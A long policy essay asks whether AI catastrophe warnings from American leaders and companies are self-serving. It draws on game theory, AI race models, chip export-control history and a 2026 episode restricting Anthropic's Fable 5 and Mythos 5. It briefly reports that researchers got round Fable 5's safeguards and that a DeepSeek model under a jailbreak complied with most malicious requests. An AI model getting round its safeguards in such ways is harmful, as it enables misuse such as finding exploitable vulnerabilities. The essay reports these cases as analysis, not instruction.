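China's open-weight models are a much bigger offer, because they solve part of Krishnan's problem. An American company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once the Indian government has downloaded an open-weight model, it can keep running it on its own machines. The government still needs chips, and it has no guarantee that the Chinese developer will release the next version.

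The same feature makes open-weight models harder to control. Nobody can recall the copies if a model proves dangerous, and users can train away its safeguards. India wants a model that no foreigner can switch off, and this conflicts with being able to switch off a dangerous one, even if everyone's motives are honest.

China gains influence in return. WAICO reflects Beijing's ambition to lead in setting AI standards and building infrastructure, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). Countries that learn on Chinese models may later buy Chinese equipment, and Huawei showed a computing system for large data centres at the same conference. China also gains support in its quarrel with Washington. In his speech there, Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, probably referring to American export controls.

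An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said cautiously that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". Countries far behind in AI have as much reason to examine China's motives as America's, but a training course is useful whatever China hopes to get from it. Joining WAICO also doesn't commit a country to dismissing catastrophe warnings, since Xi used the same speech to call for greater awareness of risks and for AI to stay under human control.

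### Does being behind predict distrust?

How far a country is behind in AI seems to predict what its government asks for much better than it predicts whether the government distrusts the warnings. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and acknowledged concerns about loss of control. Signing required little of them, so it is weak evidence that they believed the warning, though it is stronger evidence of belief than the silence in Delhi is of distrust.

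One government can easily hold these positions together, as Brazil has. It signed the Bletchley declaration, joined Japan in leading the Delhi summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, endorsed the Delhi declaration and then became a founding member of WAICO. Ministers also met AI safety experts in Delhi to discuss how developing countries could act together on frontier AI safety, according to NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a post on an Indian government website.

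Rich countries behind the frontier do not all behave alike either. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, and its then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had acknowledged that superintelligent AI might threaten human existence. France also signed the Bletchley declaration, but when it hosted the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, it turned to other subjects. Transformer accuses President Emmanuel Macron of abandoning the focus on safety, and Chesterman writes that many attendees described something closer to a trade show.

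Nidhi Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, gives a more positive account of the Paris summit, saying it broadened the agenda to include the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. France also has its own model developer, Mistral, and wants investment, which could explain the change even if the government believed in the risk. None of these accounts shows that the French government thought the warnings were false or insincere.

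Being ahead in AI does not make a government receptive to these warnings either. Trump, whose country leads, called efforts to slow AI down a conspiracy. The Indian officials who saw no reason to pause their own research still said they were concerned about safety.

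## What can a government learn from a warning by an interested rival?

A government can learn something from a warning even when the person giving it stands to gain. How much it can learn depends on how often that person would have given the same warning if there had been little danger. Ma Jihua complains that anyone who struggles to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, which amounts to saying that leaders would nearly always give the warning, even if there were little danger.

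### Updating on a warning

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Let H mean that the risk of catastrophe is high, L that it is low, and W that the leader warns of it. Then

$$P(H\mid W)=\frac{P(W\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(W\mid H)\,P(H)+P(W\mid L)\,P(L)}$$

P(H) is the prior, the probability the follower assigned to a high risk before hearing the warning. P(W|H) is the probability that the leader warns if the risk is high. P(W|L) is the false-alarm rate, the probability that the leader warns if the risk is low.

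Suppose a follower puts the probability that the risk is high at 0.2, and the leader always warns when it is high. In 100 such situations, the risk is high in 20, so the leader gives 20 true warnings. If it also warns 80 per cent of the time when the risk is low, it gives 64 false alarms. Then 20 of its 84 warnings are true, so a warning should raise the follower's estimate only to 0.24. Now suppose that warning requires the leader to give something up, and that it warns only 10 per cent of the time when the risk is low. It then gives 8 false alarms, so 20 of its 28 warnings are true, and a warning should raise the follower's estimate to 0.71.

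A completely cynical follower, which thinks the leader would warn whether or not the risk was high, still puts the chance of high risk at 0.2. It has no reason to go lower, because the warning gives it no evidence that AI is safe and it still has its original reasons for that estimate.

The warning would be evidence of safety only if the leader warned more often when the risk was low than when it was high. This could happen if leaders hid real dangers. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that during the Manhattan Project the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. He privately urged the American government to delay, but nobody warned the rest of the world. If a leader kept quiet about half of all real dangers and gave false alarms in 80 per cent of the cases where there was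 no danger, its warning should lower the follower's estimate to 0.14. But the ladder-kicking charge is that leaders warn too much, and that alone cannot push the estimate below the prior.

In the formula, a government that does not believe in the risk has a low prior, while one that distrusts the leader's motive assumes a high false-alarm rate. The warning that required a sacrifice from the leader raised the first follower's estimate to 0.71. It would raise the estimate of a government with a prior of 0.02 to only 0.17, even if that government trusted the leader just as much.

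### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender gives a message to a less informed receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. When each side allows for the other's strategy, the sender reports only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in.

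Suppose, for example, that the danger could be anything from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The follower wants precautions equal to the danger, and the leader wants the follower to take 10 points more than that. If the follower took the leader's figures at face value, a leader who knew that the danger was 40 would report 50. The follower would start subtracting 10, the leader would respond by adding 20, and soon the follower could learn nothing from exact figures.

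The leader can still say truthfully whether the danger is above or below 30. The follower then sets precautions at the middle of the range it is told, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". When the danger is exactly 30, the leader wants precautions of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the danger is lower, the leader prefers 15, and if it is higher, the leader prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie.

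If the leader wanted 25 points more than the follower, even this rough message would fail, and the follower should ignore whatever the leader said. Crawford and Sobel show that messages can generally be more informative when the two sides' goals are closer.

Leaders and followers in AI both want to avoid a catastrophe, so their interests overlap more than Britain's and Germany's did over tariffs. A follower could reasonably believe an American company that says the danger is serious, but give much less weight to its figures. It would first discount details such as Amodei's estimate that a swarm able to take over the internet might exist within six to twelve months.

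Evidence that the listener can check is not cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A company that wanted to cause alarm and had alarming test results would normally show them, so a refusal to do so is a reason to doubt its warning. It is a weaker reason when the results would also teach people how to carry out a cyberattack.

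### When the warning costs something

A costly signal is an act that someone who did not mean what they said would be unwilling to take. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds that state leaders can use. They can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that voters at home will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) responds that mobilisation does both at once, because a government pays for the troops whatever happens and having them also raises its chance of winning a war. In Slantchev's model, bluffing is possible.

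An AI company would sink costs by keeping a finished model off the market, while a government would tie its hands by publicly promising to limit how fast its own companies develop AI. Finding out how much American companies have actually given up requires looking at their records.

A leader can give up a lot to support its warning without proving that it believes the warning. Suppose any leader would gain 50 in commercial and military advantage if its warning persuaded followers to slow down, and a leader who believed in the danger would value the added safety at another 100. Either kind of leader would give up 30 to persuade followers, but only the believer would give up 80. A follower therefore has to compare what the leader gave up with what an insincere leader could hope to gain, and for the lead in AI that gain might be enormous.

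Costly signals also show only what the sender believes. If a sincere leader judges the risk correctly 70 per cent of the time, whether it is high or low, its warning should raise the follower's estimated probability of high risk from 0.2 to 0.37, about a third of the way to 0.71. The follower is therefore right to be cautious about the leader's judgement even though the leader is sincere.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

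In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the American government, hoping to talk regulators out of the wasteful ones. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and were sometimes afraid that he would get rid of them. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this by comparison with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby vigorously for such laws. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them too because the laws shut down their competitors. Industries want regulators to protect them from competition, Yandle wrote, and a carefully written rule can do so while the public thinks its only aim is the public good.

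A bootlegger profits from a ban on alcohol, but that matters only to someone who was relying on his word that drink is harmful. A frontier AI company may likewise profit from a safety rule that its own engineers support because they are worried about the risks, and one executive can have both motives.

Altman and Musk backed Amodei's essay, but a government that thinks all three men's companies would gain from a slowdown should not count this as three independent warnings, because the same motive could lead each of them to exaggerate. Beijing has a more credible source at home in the Chinese standards body that listed recursive self-improvement among the things to watch, since that body had no American lead to protect.

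Bootleggers and Baptists can also want different versions of the same law. Baptists, unlike bootleggers, would also want the police to raid illegal stills. A follower can likewise look for the parts of a proposal that hold back the leader's rivals but do little about the danger. Yandle warned that uniform rules are easy to enforce and have "a false ring of fairness". His warning applies to a worldwide halt to training on a single date.

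### The same belief and opposite choices

Even if a leader and a follower agreed about the danger, they could disagree about what to do. Suppose each would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and both believe that a joint slowdown would make one five percentage points less likely. That reduction in risk is worth 50 to each side. The leader would lose 20 in delayed profits, so it would still favor the slowdown. The follower would be frozen in second place, which it counts as a loss of 80, so it would refuse.

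| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lower risk | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of slowing down | 20 | 80 |
| Net result | +30 | −30 |

The follower refuses the slowdown even though it believes the warning. The leader would accept a slowdown that cut the risk by more than two points, but the follower would accept only one that cut it by more than eight. If the cut were between two and eight points, they would agree about the danger and still disagree about the remedy. An outsider who saw only the refusal could not tell whether the follower believed the warning or thought it was a lie.

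More evidence about AI would change the follower's answer only if it pushed the figure above eight points. Better terms could change the answer sooner. In this example the leader's gain equals the follower's loss, so the leader has nothing to spare for compensation. But if the follower lost 60 by coming second, the leader could hand over benefits worth 20 and each side would come out 10 ahead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse a bargain of this type, in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

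The 80 matters as much as the five points but is much harder to check. It depends on how a government thinks coming second would affect its security and wealth. A country that expected the leader to use advanced AI against it might put the figure far higher.

### What models of technology races add

In models of AI races, competitors make the danger worse while fully understanding it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity between the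 teams, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability and that enmity between the teams is 0.8. The leader then chooses a safety level of only 0.25, accepting a 75 per cent chance of disaster. To draw level, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, which would give it a 5 per cent chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth the same to it, because that offers a 25 per cent chance of an outcome it values a fifth as much as its own success. If the leader took any more care, the second team would do better by overtaking, so the leader takes no more.

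Emery-Xu and his co-authors adapted the model to two states and added luck, so that the better performer does not always win. Both states agree about the consequences of carelessness. When luck matters little, the result for the leader is the same, but the follower is even more reckless and would choose 0.05 in the earlier example. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, so both take more care.

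Knowledge of a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous in these models. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information usually makes a race safer than one in which each state knows only its own strength, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. But when a small lead can decide the race, states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Published estimates put China's lag at roughly four to eight months, which is a small gap. If a lead that short could settle who dominates, the model predicts dangerous haste on both sides.

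Some followers hold back from using risky technology. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the follower does not use it without catching up if the follower is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile. Most distant followers resemble this weaker competitor more than they resemble China. Others may be willing to stop but unable to stop alone. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that share the risk of a disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rivals do. If companies cannot reliably see whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up. Governments that cannot inspect each other's data centres would face a similar problem.

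Some experimental evidence suggests that position in a race affects how people behave when the rules fix the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people up and had them choose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but it raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

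Players chose the unsafe option about as often when that maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60. They chose it more often when they were behind and when their opponent had just chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is fragile, because Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned that analysis and the effect was statistically significant in only one of its two fullest versions. Unsafe players also endangered only themselves, whereas a loss of control over AI could harm every country.

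A warning can even speed up a race because the listener believes it. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and his co-authors say he hoped the United States would decide it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did believe the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building faster. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Anyone who warns that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet is also describing a very powerful weapon, and a country that is behind may want one if it believes the warning.

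### The listener's own bias

People also tend to think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary, which the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger called reactive devaluation. In an early experiment, Stillinger and her colleagues stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. They told some people that the plan came from President Reagan, some that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and some that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. When the plan was attributed to Reagan, 90 per cent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80 per cent for the analysts and 44 per cent for Gorbachev.

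Part of that drop may have been sensible. A pedestrian cannot easily work out what an arms treaty would do, and Gorbachev's support for it is a clue that it suits Moscow. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) argues that it is reasonable to consider an opponent's support when the value of a proposal is uncertain. The experiment therefore shows that the name mattered a great deal, but it cannot show how much of the effect was prejudice.

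*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) repeated the test with people who had far more at stake. Israeli Jews thought less of a real Israeli peace plan when they believed Palestinians had written it. Both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. A domestic source could have a similar effect. Jewish hawks thought a proposal was bad for their own people when they heard that it came from a dovish Israeli government, but Jewish doves did not.

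Participants in these experiments judged whether a proposal was fair or attractive, while a catastrophe warning is a claim about the world, so the results apply most directly to what Amodei asked governments to do. A Chinese official who reads his essay should expect to find the safety proposals less fair than if a Chinese scientist had written them, and could try reading them without Amodei's name attached. American officials should expect to undervalue Chinese complaints about exclusive clubs for the same reason.

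A follower can also have a motive to judge the risk small. In the example of the slowdown, a follower that became convinced that the danger was much larger would have to give up its hope of first place, a loss of 80. If it concludes that the danger is slight, it can keep racing with a clear conscience. A ministry that has promised jobs and investment from AI has a similar motive. This doesn't show that any particular government has fooled itself. Leaders can also find the danger inconvenient, since a slowdown would cost their own companies money.

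The same arithmetic therefore applies to reassurance. Suppose a third country, such as Kenya, thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the risk is high, and then hears a Chinese or American official say that it is small. If the official would always say this when the risk was low, and 90 per cent of the time when it was high, Kenya should lower its estimate to about 0.18.

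## Do the leaders' own actions support the charge?

American officials have said openly that they want to stay ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change in US export control policy. The United States had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips.

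Sullivan gave economic and military reasons, and did not mention loss of control or any other AI catastrophe. This weakens one version of the ladder-kicking charge, because a government that publicly says it wants the biggest possible lead has little need for a pretext. But any later warning from Washington comes from a government that has already said it wants that lead. That October, China Daily (2022) contrasted Sullivan's words with the official explanation that chip restrictions were meant to keep China from using the chips for military purposes.

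### Chips, from 2022 to 2025

Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the rules as designed to freeze China's advanced chip production. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* explains that the rules could reach companies in other countries because all high-end chips have some connection to the United States. China had no substitutes of equal quality.

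Sullivan later defended the controls as narrow. He said in 2024 that it made no sense to sell advanced technology to countries that could use it to gain a military advantage, but that it would also be a mistake to go back to the Cold War, when rivals hardly traded at all (Medill on the Hill, *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls*, 2024). For AI, trying to deny rivals a military advantage is not very different from wanting a lead, because the same chips can train a customer-service model or one that finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

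Fear of very powerful AI did play a part behind the scenes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that Biden's policy came partly from a belief that whoever first built AI as capable as people would dominate permanently. Citing a WIRED report, it traces the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra. Transformer has some reason to avoid criticizing this network, since its main funder also funded two of the research groups involved.

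Washington has changed the rules many times since, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | What Washington did | Foreign access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covered the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
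| January 2025 | Issued the AI diffusion rule, with quotas for most countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Withdrew the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Said it would license H20 sales again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government | Looser |

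The diffusion rule, the tiered system that Gupta and Reddie criticise, is the best evidence that the restrictions went beyond China. Only 18 close allies could buy chips freely, and the countries given quotas included India, Poland and Switzerland. Officials reasonably wanted to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the most powerful models in secure data centres. But the rule also made it easier for large American cloud companies to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. It is much easier to see how this condition would protect American leadership than how it would prevent a catastrophe.

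The Trump administration withdrew the rule just before most of its requirements took effect, so it did little direct harm, but governments in the middle tier still learned how Washington had ranked them.

### Safety and leadership in the same documents

By 2024 Sullivan was talking about safety too, but as a way for America to win. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said American companies had given the country "a lead that we want to extend". He argued that trustworthy AI would spread faster, just as safety standards had once let trains run faster. He also mentioned talks about AI risk with Chinese officials in Geneva that May. A Chinese reader of the speech would have found an argument for careful testing but no suggestion that America should slow down.

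Anthropic ties safety to American leadership even more closely. Its *2028* (2026) describes two futures, one in which the United States is far ahead of China and one in which the two are nearly even. The company wants to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". To get there, it asks Washington to tighten the chip controls, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and promote American AI abroad.

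The first two requests can be defended on safety grounds. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common technique for getting round safeguards, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results.

Promoting American exports is harder to justify on safety grounds. In the future Anthropic prefers, Chinese companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. That would be excellent for Anthropic's business, whether or not it made AI safer.

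Chhabra, one of the officials linked to the 2022 controls, is now Anthropic's head of national security. In December 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that America and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible", which is Sullivan's phrase almost word for word. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) also proposed voluntary standards under which developers would test their models before release and publish the results. He expected that, as a "natural outcome", allied countries would come to prefer American models.

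This fits Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists. The standard is sensible, and a Chinese company could meet it by testing its models and publishing the results. But Chhabra also wanted the framework to build agreement on the dangers of Chinese models, so it would treat Chinese companies as untrustworthy from the start.

OpenAI has also invoked China for its own ends. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. The episode casts doubt on Altman's claims about China, though he was not warning about AI escaping control.

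### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The quickest restriction came in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, to defend against cyberattacks.

Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

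Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the controls were imposed because Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. It also reports that the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its partners.

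The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, calls it a reversal. The order was an odd step for an administration that was promoting American AI abroad.

The order looks at first like strong evidence for the ladder-kicking charge. It named only foreigners, though an American criminal can misuse an unsafe model just as easily. American organisations were also the first to get Mythos 5 back. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said work on approving Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

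Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wanted to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. In the fuller quotation, he was talking about agreement across the US government, which is less sinister.

The order's focus on foreigners also has an innocent explanation. Export controls restrict what foreigners can get, so officials who wanted to stop a product quickly, and had no other legal power to do it, would have had to write the order this way. The order also did immediate damage to an American company. Anthropic, the company that warns most about AI, objected to the restriction and said that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including a Chinese one, Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order kept very little from China that China did not already have.

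The episode did justify India's fear of abrupt cut-offs. The end of the order changed nothing for Chinese users, because Anthropic itself bars them. Chinese officials resent being denied Mythos even for ordinary use and fear that America could turn it into a weapon, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*.

### Have the controls kept China behind?

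The chip controls have clearly made computing power scarcer in China, though a policy meant to preserve a lead can fail to do so. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's AI chips will provide only 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies say the shortage holds them back, and they have less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate the effect of American policy.

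Yet after almost four years of export controls, China's best released models were only about four to eight months behind America's. Anthropic says this is because Chinese companies get round the rules. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the rules cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. Other Chinese companies distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs.

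All of this may be true, but it makes Anthropic's position hard to test. Anthropic can take a growing gap as evidence that the controls are working and a shrinking one as evidence that Washington should enforce them better. Nobody knows how far behind China would be without the controls. They may also have pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip, or encouraged Beijing to build up its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls.

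The Chinese side has a similar problem. China Daily's editorial on Amodei's essay called the chip controls a failure and also accused American companies of protecting their dominance. Both claims can be true, but the better Chinese companies do without the best chips, the less the controls can have harmed them.

The controls have probably slowed China down, by an amount that nobody has measured well.

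### Do the people who warn mean it?

The idea that machines might escape human control is much older than the rivalry over AI. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described what is now called recursive self-improvement and worried about whether the machines would stay docile. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, when Beijing published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

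Many recent warnings also come from people with no lead to protect. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman and Amodei signed it. So did Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian academic; Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely; and Zhang Yaqin and Zeng Yi, two prominent scientists in Beijing.

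A government suspicious of Anthropic can ignore everything the company says and still find serious people who are worried. Their worry doesn't prove that any particular executive is sincere, since a company can make use of a fear it did not invent.

The companies' own sacrifices are better evidence about the companies themselves. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or paused training at some commercial cost. Anthropic did not put Mythos 5 on general sale. It set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse many harmless requests, knowing that this would annoy customers, and after the June order it added another filter that refused still more. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help catch misuse, and says it lost business as a result.

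These sacrifices are real but modest, and most of what is known about them comes from Anthropic. A company afraid of lawsuits might have made them too. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so that restriction is also weak evidence of what OpenAI believes.

A leader that pauses alone lets its followers catch up, which is the opposite of kicking away the ladder. The longer the pause, the stronger the evidence against the charge. If Chinese companies kept going, a one-month pause by all the leading American companies would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a four-to-eight-month lead. A company that stops for only a few weeks does not risk much of the lead its critics think it is protecting.

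In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Chhabra says that this put national security ahead of near-term profit. The decision shows that Anthropic is serious about holding China back, but it isn't evidence that the company fears loss of control, because a company without that fear could have done the same.

Anthropic has also asked for laws that would bind it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that independent testers check the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and that the government be able to block a model that fails. Yet Anthropic objected when the government did block one of its models. Anthropic says it wants a fair and open legal process, and the June order came with no written evidence. The complaint is reasonable, but a company that liked safety rules only in theory would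 make it too.

Amodei probably believes his warnings. He keeps asking for rules that would restrict his own company, and independent scientists share his fears. He also openly wants America to stay ahead.

### Washington is often not the one warning

The ladder-kicking charge assumes that the leading country is also the one giving the warnings, which has mostly been untrue of the United States under Trump. Trump has called the fears about AI a hoax. One of his AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction and said it had been "effectively proven wrong".

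Vice President J. D. Vance made a version of the ladder-kicking charge at the Paris summit in February 2025. He said that when a huge incumbent company asks for safety rules, people should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He was concerned about harm to American start-ups, but his reasoning was the same as Ma Jihua's.

Vance's side has interests too. He used to work for a venture capital firm founded by Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to support his Senate campaign. Investors in young AI companies have good reason to dislike expensive safety rules.

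American opponents of AI safety rules have often cited the race with China. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta used similar arguments against state laws in 2025. If catastrophe warnings were mainly a tool for keeping America ahead, the people most eager to stay ahead would be repeating them, but many of those people are arguing against safety rules instead.

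But officials who reject the warnings still want to lead. In 2021 Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said that America could not let China write the rules for AI, as Fromer and Klein reported in *US and allies must set ‘democratic’ rules for artificial intelligence*. The Trump administration disagreed with Biden's about a great deal but agreed on this, and in 2026 its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

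The looser chip sales must be read the same way. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to be driven to make its own. He defined winning as the whole world using American technology. Nvidia, which wanted to sell the chips, argued much the same. The sales therefore don't show that Washington gave up its lead, but it was willing to sell a rival some of what that rival needed to catch up, which is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to hold other countries back.

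Less than a week before Trump announced that he would allow the sale of H200-class chips to China, Chhabra had urged senators to resist it. The Americans most worried about advanced AI wanted to keep the chips from China, while those who dismissed the worry were ready to sell them. To a Chinese official, it must look as if anyone who takes the danger seriously also opposes China, which would make the warnings hard to accept even if they were all sincere.

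American talk of winning has also made things harder for people in China who want safety rules. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. It came out during an AI conference in Shanghai. An American researcher who was there reported that a Chinese participant said the plan made it very difficult to argue for guardrails in China.

### Can a lead buy time for safety?

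Anthropic argues that it doesn't have to choose between safety and leadership. If Chinese companies are close behind, it says, American ones will rush their models to market and skip tests, and governments will be afraid to regulate. With a lead of a year or two, they would have time to be careful. Anthropic also thinks talks with China about safety go best when America is far ahead.

The AI race model by Armstrong and his colleagues supports the first part of this. In the example with an enmity of 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.25. If its lead doubled to 0.4, it would choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 50 per cent.

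But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. In Anthropic's preferred future, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and its lead is still growing, which suggests that nobody has slowed down much. American companies also race each other, so a two-year lead over China would not stop Anthropic from worrying about OpenAI's next release.

The argument would equally support a Chinese lead, which would give Chinese companies the same time to be careful. Anthropic prefers an American lead because it trusts democracies, but not the Chinese Communist Party, with powerful AI. Many people outside China would agree, given how the party already uses AI for surveillance and censorship, but the Chinese government cannot be expected to.

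China would also have to consider what the leader might do with its lead besides making AI safe. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War US Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and strategic competition as well as AI governance. In the race model, a follower gains nothing from a more careful leader if it considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

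Amodei's coalition of democracies would share chips among its members and deny them to everyone outside, but it would gradually admit any country that met its standards, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. One of the standards is to reject AI-powered repression. Transformer describes an earlier version of the plan in which authoritarian countries could become liberal democracies and share in the benefits of AI, or face a coalition with a superior AI-equipped military. China's leaders could believe everything Amodei has written about the dangers of AI and still refuse those terms, because accepting them would mean giving up their hold on power.

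## Were critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty right, and did they mean it?

Nuclear weapons caused a similar quarrel long before AI did. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union said the offer was a way to keep the American monopoly. Two decades later the same two countries drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. India and Brazil then accused both superpowers of trying to keep a monopoly, as the Soviet Union had once accused the United States.

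These disputes are old enough that we can compare what the critics said with what they did later. We also have some of the Soviet leaders' private messages.

### Who should disarm first?

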